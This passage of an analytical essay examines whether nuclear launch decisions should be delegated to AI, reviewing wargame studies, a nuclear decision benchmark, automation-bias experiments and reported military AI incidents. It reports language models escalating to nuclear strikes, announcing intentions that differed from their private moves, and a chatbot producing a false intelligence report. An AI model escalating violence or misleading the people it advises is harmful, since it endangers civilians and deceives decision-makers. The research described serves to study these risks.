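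Each turn had three steps. In the reflection step, the model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to predict. It then forecast the opponent's next move and gave its confidence in that forecast. In the decision step, it announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Once a side reached the nuclear options, each move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made it one to three levels more severe. The opponent saw the resulting action but did not know it was accidental.

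The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Level reached | What it includes | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | Alerts, deployments, tests and threats, or anything higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" | A limited nuclear strike, or anything higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat | A threat to destroy cities, or anything higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
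| Strategic war | A nuclear attack on the capital and cities | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The second row overstates nuclear use, because threats against cities rank above tactical strikes on the ladder. A model that made such a threat without firing anything would still count under "tactical use". Payne reports that at least one side crossed the tactical-use threshold in 95 per cent of games, or 20 of the 21. He also mentions three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Even if nobody fired later in those games, nuclear weapons would still have been used in 17 of the 21, about four in five.

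Full strategic war was much rarer than the last row suggests. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic war in roughly 650 moves, in a scenario with a warning of an imminent enemy attack. The accidents still matter for delegation, because a machine that reliably stops one step short of catastrophe is not safe if a failure in the system around it can escalate its actions.

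No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest move any model made was to return to pre-crisis positions, in about 7 per cent of choices. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules of the game partly explain it. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, so a side that made a concession would normally lose territory. A side with a big enough lead also won outright, even after a nuclear exchange.

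### Deadlines and desperate moves

Nine games had a limit of 40 turns but no other deadline. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, though in half of them one side won well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its highest move in each game also rose, from a median of deploying nuclear weapons near the front to somewhere between threatening cities and issuing a final warning. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. It beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline.

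In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, began to discount its warnings. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident in the game turned them into an attack on cities.

A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it very cautious. A deadline in Payne's games was the turn on which the current position became final, and the models still went through the same three steps as before. The deadlines therefore tested how a model behaves when it is about to lose. That is closer to the situation of a government losing a war than to that of a president with six minutes to decide, so these results do not show that short warning makes models reckless.

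The deadline games also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the model read that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, it read that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

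### Credible threats that did not calm the crisis

Payne concludes that conflict accelerated when both sides believed each other's threats, because that belief led each side to try to escalate first. Strategists usually expect such belief to make a crisis steadier. If machines in general behaved this way, it would weaken one of the main reasons for automating retaliation.

The evidence on whether credibility speeds up escalation comes from three games in which a model played itself. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other highly credible, crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which distrusted each other, reached the nuclear level on turn 1. The Claude game shows that credible threats can fail to calm a crisis, but the other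 two games don't suggest that credibility speeds up escalation.

Nuclear threats and strikes often failed to make an opponent back down. After a move at the tactical level or above, the other side de-escalated in 14 or 18 per cent of cases, depending on which of the paper's two counts is used. The rules may again be partly responsible. In the deterrence game described earlier, the challenger stood to lose twenty times what it could gain. In Payne's game, a side hit by a nuclear strike lost territory and forces but could recover and still win, so a player had less reason to fear retaliation than a real government does.

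### Asking the same question five times

It is hard to tell from a tournament of 21 games whether a model's behavior is habitual or due to chance. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had already found that five models gave inconsistent answers when they received the same wargame prompt again. In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which studied the problem on a much larger scale. About half of its 151 scenarios concern escalation, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country that the model advises and added sentences that raise the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times.

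In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

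A model's five answers to an escalation prompt all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44 per cent of the time. The researchers also used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers and shuffled the options before each run, which may also have added to the variation. A more serious problem is that for 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 42 per cent. A president who consulted such a model once would not know that a second try might have produced the opposite advice.

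The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added sentences did. On average, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. Still, seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which perhaps has the most reason to automate decisions on nuclear use. The added sentences, which said that the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, increased the share of nuclear answers by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

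Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so we don't know whether officials would have made fewer nuclear threats than the models, or given more consistent answers if asked five times.

### The same prompt in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), also published in August, tested whether the language of a prompt changes the decision. Each of nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival, Beta, had none. Launching would eliminate Beta and win the game with no possibility of retaliation. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected to win, and there was no mention of civilians or ethics. Each model answered each version of the prompt 30 times. The table shows how often three of the models launched.

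| Alpha's position | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English / Japanese | Gemini Pro 3.1, English / Japanese | GPT-5.2, English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing, 10% of the resource to 55% | 97% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Level, 30% each | 93% / 17% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% |
| Winning, 55% to 10% | 40% / 0% | 53% / 13% | 100% / 97% |

The two other Claude models were also more restrained in Japanese. The remaining models, much like GPT-5.2, launched in most conditions regardless of language.

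Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When Alpha was already winning, Claude launched 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. The instruction to write out its analysis in English by itself raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. An official adding such an instruction to a prompt would probably think it harmless.

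One proposed explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. Claude's reasoning in Japanese did mention moral duty and lost lives more often, although the word "Hiroshima" appeared in only one of 8,646 reasoning passages across all the models. The French results complicate this explanation, because when Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet never launched in French and Gemini Pro always did. Language clearly affects some models, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the effect from a country's history alone.

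### Are the models aggressive, or the games?

Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models reveal something about the models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a good reason not to use such games to predict how people would act in a war. The objection is weaker when the question is whether to delegate decisions to a model, because a government needs to know what the model would do before delegating to it.

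They also suggest that models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while their private doubts seldom reach the training data. Rivera and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2024. None of these experiments tested it directly, which would require training otherwise identical models on different texts. The results of the language study are loosely consistent with it. But GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base were presumably trained on much the same texts and behaved very differently, so those texts cannot be the whole explanation.

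In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suspect that the design of the games leads AI players to escalate. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war. They used nuclear weapons only when Red was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

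League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times, and they say so few runs cannot settle the cause. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. This freedom does not seem to be enough to prevent escalation, which still occurred in the third version, where players had it too. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, varying the goal and the menu separately.

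GPT-5.2's record gives their suspicion some support. It was restrained in Payne's open-ended games and almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, which had no score to win. In Touchent's game, where the prompt demanded victory and set no penalty for a launch, it launched nearly every time, even when it was already winning. A demand for victory can lead a model to use nuclear weapons, but how readily it does so depends on the model. Given the same English prompt and goal, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when Alpha was losing and in none when Alpha was level or ahead.

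Researchers have tested some other objections only in part:

- **Fixed menus.** Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with an added "None of the above" option. Models took it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and more often elsewhere, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions. The menus therefore leave out some advice that models would give, but they probably do not create the nuclear threats.
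- **Fictional stakes.** A model may treat a crisis as a game because it is one. In *Human vs. Machine*, stressing that the players were only role-playing made no detectable difference to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On the other hand, Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that refuses is not much use as an automatic launcher, though a government could train the refusal away.
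- **Old models.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models in these studies. Comparing generations is difficult because the tests changed too. Claude 2.0 was among the calmest models in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the most consistent hawk in Payne's tournament, but they played different games.

A model may also repeat history instead of responding to events in the game. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier. More capable models may do this less, but a nuclear war would have no history to repeat, so a model's behavior in one would be hard to check beforehand.

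### How the results could affect the case for delegation

Erratic behaviour should make leaders less willing to delegate. A commander can question an officer who changes his mind, but a model may recommend a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next, with a fluent argument for each. This concern applies most to delegating judgement to a machine. It barely applies to preset launch, which does not need a language model, so a state determined to automate might see these results as a reason to prefer fixed rules.

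Skilful play could have the opposite effect. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game, made the most accurate forecasts in the tournament, and repeatedly threatened cities without ever attacking them. It did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than announced when they were high. Geist and Lohn expected commanders to trust an AI that had proved itself in wargames, and a record like this might persuade them. That trust would be premature, because Claude's opponents were other language models, the rules rewarded escalation, and adding a deadline turned its wins over GPT-5.2 into losses.

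Consistency can make a model easier to exploit. An enemy that can obtain the same model, or a similar one, can rehearse the crisis thousands of times to look for a provocation that the model does not respond to. Claude did something similar within Payne's open-ended games, where it learned that GPT-5.2 would not respond and used this to take territory. A consistent model is also not necessarily cautious. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer five times out of five far more often than any other model, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

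## How advice can become the decision

A government that has seen these results may refuse to let a language model decide anything about nuclear weapons, but its leaders may still end up doing what a model suggests, even if nobody orders decisions to be delegated to it. If software selects the evidence, ranks the threats, drafts the options and shows how much time is left, a president who approves one of the options has made only the last part of the decision. On the scale of six degrees, the state has then moved from recommending to hurried approval without changing any rule.

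A leader doesn't have to trust the software as much as Geist and Lohn expected. Even a leader who doubts it can end up following its advice if the other options disappear before anyone asks for a decision.

### An alert about missile launchers

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes an imagined military exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving and a worried official fears the worst. Hays describes a similar moment in a crisis over the Baltic, in which Russia disperses its mobile missiles, intruders get into NATO's command networks, and American satellites pick up heat that might come from missiles about to launch.

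Suppose the rival is moving the launchers to hide them because it expects an attack. The best response would be to tell the rival privately that no attack is coming, and then wait. The table shows how this alert would move through a hypothetical decision-support system.

| Stage | What the software does | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting data | Picks the 40 reports, out of 3,000 that night, that resemble past launch preparations | An embassy cable that describes how frightened the rival's generals are |
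| Ranking threats | Puts preparation for an attack at 60 per cent and shows it as the headline | The 30 per cent chance that the launchers are hiding |
| Drafting options | Offers a higher nuclear alert, a cyberattack on the launchers' communications or a conventional strike | Sending a message, or doing nothing |
| Setting the clock | Allows ten minutes, because the launchers could fire in fifteen | The next satellite pass, in forty minutes, which might settle the question |

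The software has reported nothing false. The president picks the higher alert, the mildest option on the screen, and may even consider it a win for caution. The rival, which already feared an attack, then sees its enemy's nuclear forces getting ready.

This can happen even if each stage works well most of the time. If each of the four stages keeps the best available course nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent, that course reaches the president about 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In practice the mistakes would probably be linked, since software that has ranked an attack as the most likely explanation will draft options for dealing with an attack.

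Human staffs also filter what a leader sees. In 1962 Kennedy's advisers first leaned towards an air strike on Cuba and took several days to settle on a blockade. But Kennedy could ask his advisers why they had dropped an option, and they came from departments that disagreed with each other. A single system that performs all four stages does not expose a leader to such disagreement.

Hays grades the risks of using AI in nuclear command. His highest category includes crisis advice that people treat as authoritative under time pressure, alongside a machine that launches without permission. He rates the automatic sorting of information in command centres as a medium risk because it can change how leaders see the battlefield. He gives the same rating to software that reroutes messages around a damaged network and accidentally leaves out someone who should have taken part. He calls this a partial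 "de-facto devolution" of authority.

### How a list of options changes the choice

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that algorithms will give commanders menus that leave out more creative solutions. A menu can also change which of the listed options people prefer. Slovic and Lin show this using the survey of nearly 3,000 Americans mentioned earlier. Respondents read about a winnable ground war with Iran, which a nuclear strike on a major city would end sooner and with no further deaths among American troops. Support for the strike was almost the same whether respondents read that it would kill 100,000 civilians (31.6 per cent) or 2 million (27.6 per cent).

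Respondents later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but the smaller one now looked moderate, and support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent. Software that added a worse nuclear option to the list could therefore raise support for a nuclear attack by about ten percentage points without stating anything false. The size of the effect is uncertain because the same people answered twice, and they were ordinary adults with no advisers to consult.

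Slovic and Lin explain the similar support for the two strikes by psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep up with the number of victims. They add that people can attend to only a few things at once. Saving troops or stopping an attack is more vivid than the ruined harvests and mass starvation after a nuclear war. AI adds warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can absorb them. More accurate information would not solve this problem, since the respondents had accurate casualty figures and still gave them little weight.

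No AI advised anyone in the survey, so applying its findings to machine advice is an argument by analogy. A case Hays mentions gives the analogy some support. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner within minutes of detecting it. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They were frightened and under time pressure, and they misread the system's data.

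### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. Shanahan expects this bias to be especially dangerous in a crisis, when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and everyone is under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, varies with experience of AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them change their answers after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

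If officials follow the same curve, the risky time comes after they have used AI for office work for a while and found it helpful. This is only an inference, because the experiment compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Still, the experiment suggests that a short training course could make matters worse by taking officers from suspicion to overconfidence.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. Merely having access to its advice almost eliminated people's willingness to decline, whether they asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. People with access answered correctly about a third as often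 as people without AI, yet were nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes reduced the problem but did not remove it.

This matters for missile warning because an officer's best answer is sometimes "we don't know yet," which keeps the decision open while more evidence arrives.

Relying on a machine can still be sensible on average. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Wharton School study in which people who adopted AI answers uncritically did better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. An officer who is right 80 per cent of the time alone should usually follow software that is right 95 per cent of the time. But the software's accuracy would have been measured in peacetime, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between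 peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. If the software's accuracy fell to 60 per cent in a crisis, the officer would do better alone but would have no way of knowing it.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how officers or senior officials use AI advice against a clock. One could do so fairly cheaply. Approval rates would not be enough, because a commander who approves 95 recommendations in 100 may have checked them all and found 95 good ones. Researchers would have to give officers the same evidence with different recommendations and calculate

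influence = share who choose an action when the software recommends it − share who choose it when the software recommends something else.

If 80 per cent of officers raise the alert level when the software recommends it, and 30 per cent do so when it recommends waiting, the software's influence is 50 percentage points. An influence of zero means the officers are ignoring the advice, and 100 means the software is making the decision.

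### What American nuclear forces are adopting

In March 2025 General Cotton told the Senate that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", in testimony that Hays quotes. Cotton also promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. This promise covers advice as well as launch, but it does not specify how much of the machine's work the human has to check. He spoke of bridging "the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that most of the adoption had yet to happen.

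Public plans, programmes that have money and systems in daily use are easy to confuse. The table separates them.

| Status | Example | Connection to nuclear decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Strategic Command's plan to speed up human decisions with AI | Direct, but the statement names no particular system |
| Announced | Pentagon software to find connections across satellite, radar and intelligence data | Could feed missile warning |
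| Experimental | Missile Defense Agency algorithms that pick out missile tracks from clutter | Could feed missile warning |
| Funded | A $2.8 billion contract for two strategic communications satellites | Direct, but the design only leaves room for AI later |
| Funded | An Air Force network that uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it | Not formally part of nuclear operations |
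| In use | Automatic recognition of rocket plumes by warning satellites, since the 1970s | Direct, but much older than today's AI |
| In use | Maven, which analyses intelligence for conventional targeting | Indirect |

Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical points of nuclear decision-making. Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI tools into both conventional and nuclear command. The public record supports Kimball on conventional systems and on research into warning, but it shows no working AI adviser for nuclear decisions, though one could exist in secret.

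Futurism, summarising a Politico article, quotes a claim that combatant commanders have asked for someone who could take all the results of a wargame and use them in a real crisis. It also quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how AI should be used in nuclear command.

AI could begin advising on nuclear decisions without a formal programme. Shanahan considers it almost certain that AI will enter systems next to the nuclear ones, such as intelligence sensors and conventional planning tools, and warns that people making nuclear decisions may not know it has shaped what they see. For example, an analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports for a routine assessment, which another office then uses in a briefing on nuclear options. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever anyone uses generative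 AI in work that supports those options.

Certification is supposed to keep unreliable information out of nuclear command. The main American missile-warning satellites have gone through a formal process meant to show that they will do exactly what their designers intended. Hays notes that the military is now deploying large networks of cheaper sensors faster than it can work out how to certify them. An alert from the certified satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. Nobody has settled how much weight to give data from the newer sensors, or AI software that combines it with data from the certified satellites.

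### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 provides the best recent evidence of what happens when machines give a lot of advice quickly. According to Military Times, in the first 24 hours software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds.

With enough staff, people could still have checked the targets at this pace. Ten minutes per target would take about 167 hours of work, or seven people at a time around the clock, and planners could have prepared many of the targets before the war. But the armed forces may have lacked the people. The Decoder reports that Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, but that targeting had withered as a career over two decades. Even in 2017, he could hardly find anyone to do it. A shortage of analysts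 makes targeting software more attractive and leaves fewer people to catch its mistakes. Critics at a hearing in Washington made the broader complaint that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Israel's war in Gaza offers an earlier example. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected members of Hamas, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

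On 28 February, the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Agahi. Military Times reports that people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school.

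The deaths and the role of old intelligence are well supported, but responsibility is disputed. In Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, not AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so nobody outside it knows whether a person checked the target.

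An old record can mislead people without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps. AI lets the same number of people approve many more targets, each of which may depend on a record that nobody has looked at for years. If the approval at Minab was a formality, whoever had last updated the database effectively made the decision. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. That may catch old records, but it also gives more of the checking to the machine.

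### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes another incident from that spring, in which the error began with the AI itself. An intelligence report circulated through the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship but called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Keating writes that military aircraft were already in the air, and one source said the report "almost started a war".

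The evidence for this comes from CNN's anonymous sources, who numbered four, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Central Command did not immediately comment. The source's remark about war is one person's opinion, and China might only have protested if the US had boarded the ship.

If the account is right, the chatbot only sorted information for an analyst, which is the lowest degree of delegation. It had no authority and did not recommend a boarding. By the time its mistake reached commanders, it looked like any other intelligence report. Schneider, who was an Air Force intelligence officer before she ran wargames, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their information came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source. Shanahan had warned about this hidden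 route a year earlier.

Human checking also worked in this case, though late. Officials had time to examine the report because ships move slowly. If a missile had been fifteen minutes away, they would probably have had to act on the report.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over what limits a supplier could set on military use. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to keep excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then announced that the federal government would stop using Anthropic's tools. Within hours he launched the attack on Iran using those tools, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

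The dispute is good evidence that American officials want companies to impose fewer restrictions, but weak evidence that they want machines to control nuclear weapons. A government can object to a contractor's veto over something it has no plans to do. According to Futurism, a senior official told Politico that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's two exclusions did not cover advice, so under the company's terms a model could still sort intelligence and draft options for a commander. Most of the influence described here would arise this way. Anthropic may not be able to tell when this has happened. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

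The use of Claude after the ban also suggests how hard an AI advisory tool can be to remove. Staff who have built their work around a tool cannot replace it quickly, especially at the start of a war. A president who lost confidence in a nuclear decision-support system during a crisis might likewise find that nobody could still prepare the briefing without it.

### Advice that slows a crisis down

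Machine advice could also give a leader more choices and more time. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and check sensor readings for odd patterns that point to a broken instrument. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

Hays thinks AI could model how a crisis might unfold, simulate the adversary's reactions and identify less obvious options. He wants screens that show the trade-offs between several courses of action instead of a yes-or-no prompt, so that civilian leaders have room to consider diplomacy. He points out that the designers of the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons deliberately slowed the process to leave time for human oversight.

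In the alert about the launchers, a system designed this way would show all the explanations with their probabilities, and show that a satellite would pass in forty minutes. Every list of options would include both waiting and contacting the rival. The clock would show when the country would start to lose something by waiting, which may be a long time for a state with secure submarines. The system could use the same sensors and model as before.

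The survey that Slovic and Lin describe gives this approach some support, since showing two strikes together made most supporters of the deadlier one abandon it. But the same comparison made the smaller nuclear strike more popular, which shows how easily a well-meant design can backfire. A fuller display also gives an overloaded leader more to read, so somebody has to decide what to leave out, and those decisions will again affect the outcome.

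Armed forces mostly ask for software that speeds decisions up, though software could also be built to slow them down. Cotton wants AI to accelerate decisions, and the Pentagon calls the benefit "decision advantage", which Kimball explains as processing more information more quickly. A system that often recommended waiting might be the safest available and still lose the contract to a faster competitor. Before buying either, a government could insert false recommendations into its exercises and count how many officers accept them.

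## Why leaders may refuse to delegate

A government can gradually come to follow a machine's advice without ever deciding to, but somebody has to propose an automatic launch system, pay for it and persuade the leader to accept it. There are good reasons to expect most leaders to refuse, although some of the evidence comes from a time when the available machines were poor.

### Leaders who want to keep the decision

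Geist and Lohn write that during the Cold War neither American nor Soviet officials were inclined to let computers decide on a launch, partly because they "jealously reserved this prerogative for themselves". The one notable exception was the Soviet work that led to Perimeter, and even that system left the final decision to a person.

Cold War computers were limited, but they were good enough to carry out a preset launch. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago and let the computer do the rest. The superpowers' decision not to build such a system is fairly good evidence that leaders are reluctant to delegate preset launch. It is weaker evidence about whether they would rely on a machine's judgement, since nobody could offer Brezhnev or Reagan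 a machine that reasoned about an adversary.

In 2021, Chris McGuire, Vaddi's former colleague, found no more interest in letting AI make nuclear decisions. He was then at the White House and suggested that the United States say it would not do so. He recalls Defense Department staff reacting with "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" Apparently nobody he spoke to was asking for such a system. They might still accept one in more frightening circumstances, and McGuire adds that the debate has moved very quickly since then.

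Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, makes the most sweeping claim. He argued in AI Frontiers in June 2026 that no government is likely ever to delegate nuclear launch to machines. He says that politicians rarely lack confidence in their own judgement, and that a president who would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice will not let one decide on nuclear war. He also doubts that leaders would follow a machine's advice if they disagreed with it.

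Singer thinks authoritarian rulers are even less likely to delegate. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Chinese armed forces want AI partly so that Beijing can control operations more closely. Singer cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese armed forces published, none of which involved nuclear decisions. A military would probably not advertise such a project, so the study is better evidence about ordinary procurement than about secret work.

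Self-confidence strongly discourages a leader from delegating decisions while he is alive and able to make them, but it is less likely to deter him from using a machine that acts only after his death, when he has no authority left to lose. A vain leader might even like the idea, since the machine would carry out his instructions and no successor could overrule them. Horowitz gives a better reason for him to hesitate, which is that leaders avoid limiting their options on escalation. The leader may survive the attack, or the war may take a turn he did not foresee when he gave the instructions.

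More capable AI probably won't make leaders less fond of power, but it could change what they think they are giving up by delegating. A leader who would be jealous of a machine that seems like a rival adviser may be less jealous of one that has learned his views over many years and seems likely to do what he would have done.

### The ruler who fears his generals

Rulers have always needed officers to pass on their orders and carry them out. Johnson therefore thought that a ruler who feared a coup might prefer a machine.

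Horowitz describes how autocrats protect themselves from coups by promoting officers for loyalty and by keeping several armed forces that can check one another. Robots would let them depend on fewer soldiers. A fighter pilot can turn his weapons on the regime, whereas a few loyalists in a command post could run a squadron of drones. An autocrat may also worry that officers who secretly oppose him will ignore an order to use nuclear weapons. If the order has to pass through three officers who each have a 90 per cent chance of obeying, it gets through 73 per cent of the time.

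An article from the Modern War Institute applies this reasoning to China. China keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, and there is no evidence that it has authorised officers to launch if an attack kills the leadership. Automation could let China retaliate after such an attack without authorising any general to launch. Centralised control, which Singer treats as an obstacle to automation, could therefore give leaders a reason to automate.

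McGuire similarly says in ChinaTalk that the Russians automated their system because they do not trust their own people to use the weapons. He does not think they saw a large strategic advantage in automation. Perimeter fits this explanation only partly, because it leaves the firing to officers who could refuse.

A machine also depends on people. Engineers write its software, technicians maintain it, and operators know how to activate it. There may be fewer of them than the officers they replace, but each could do more damage. A plotter who once had to win over several commanders might now need only one programmer. Horowitz notes that relying on AI would conflict with the autocrat's habit of balancing several forces against one another. The ruler could give each rival agency its own machine, but then any one of them could start a war by mistake.

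North Korea is the best available test of whether leaders will delegate, because Kim Jong Un has reason to fear both a decapitation strike and his own officers. The country's 2022 law promises an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system, and it also gives Kim sole authority over nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

North Korea's revised constitution, which South Korea released in May 2026, is clearer about who would retaliate in Kim's place. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) explains that Article 89 puts Kim in command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate a nuclear counterstrike to the Nuclear Forces Command, which belongs to a commission that he chairs. The revision also strengthened Kim by ending parliament's power to remove him as chairman and allowing him to dismiss the premier when parliament is not in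 session.

Analysts disagree about how new the arrangement is. 38 North considers it highly probable that the article only makes public what North Korea had planned for years. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls it a new delegation model that may be meant to show that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. In either case, a dictator at the height of his power has arranged for other people to take over. That counts against Singer's claim that such rulers will not hand important decisions to anyone else, and against the theory that they would trust a machine before a general. This evidence is not conclusive, because a constitution does not describe equipment and the Nuclear Forces Command could have an automatic trigger unknown to outsiders.

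### What automation would solve

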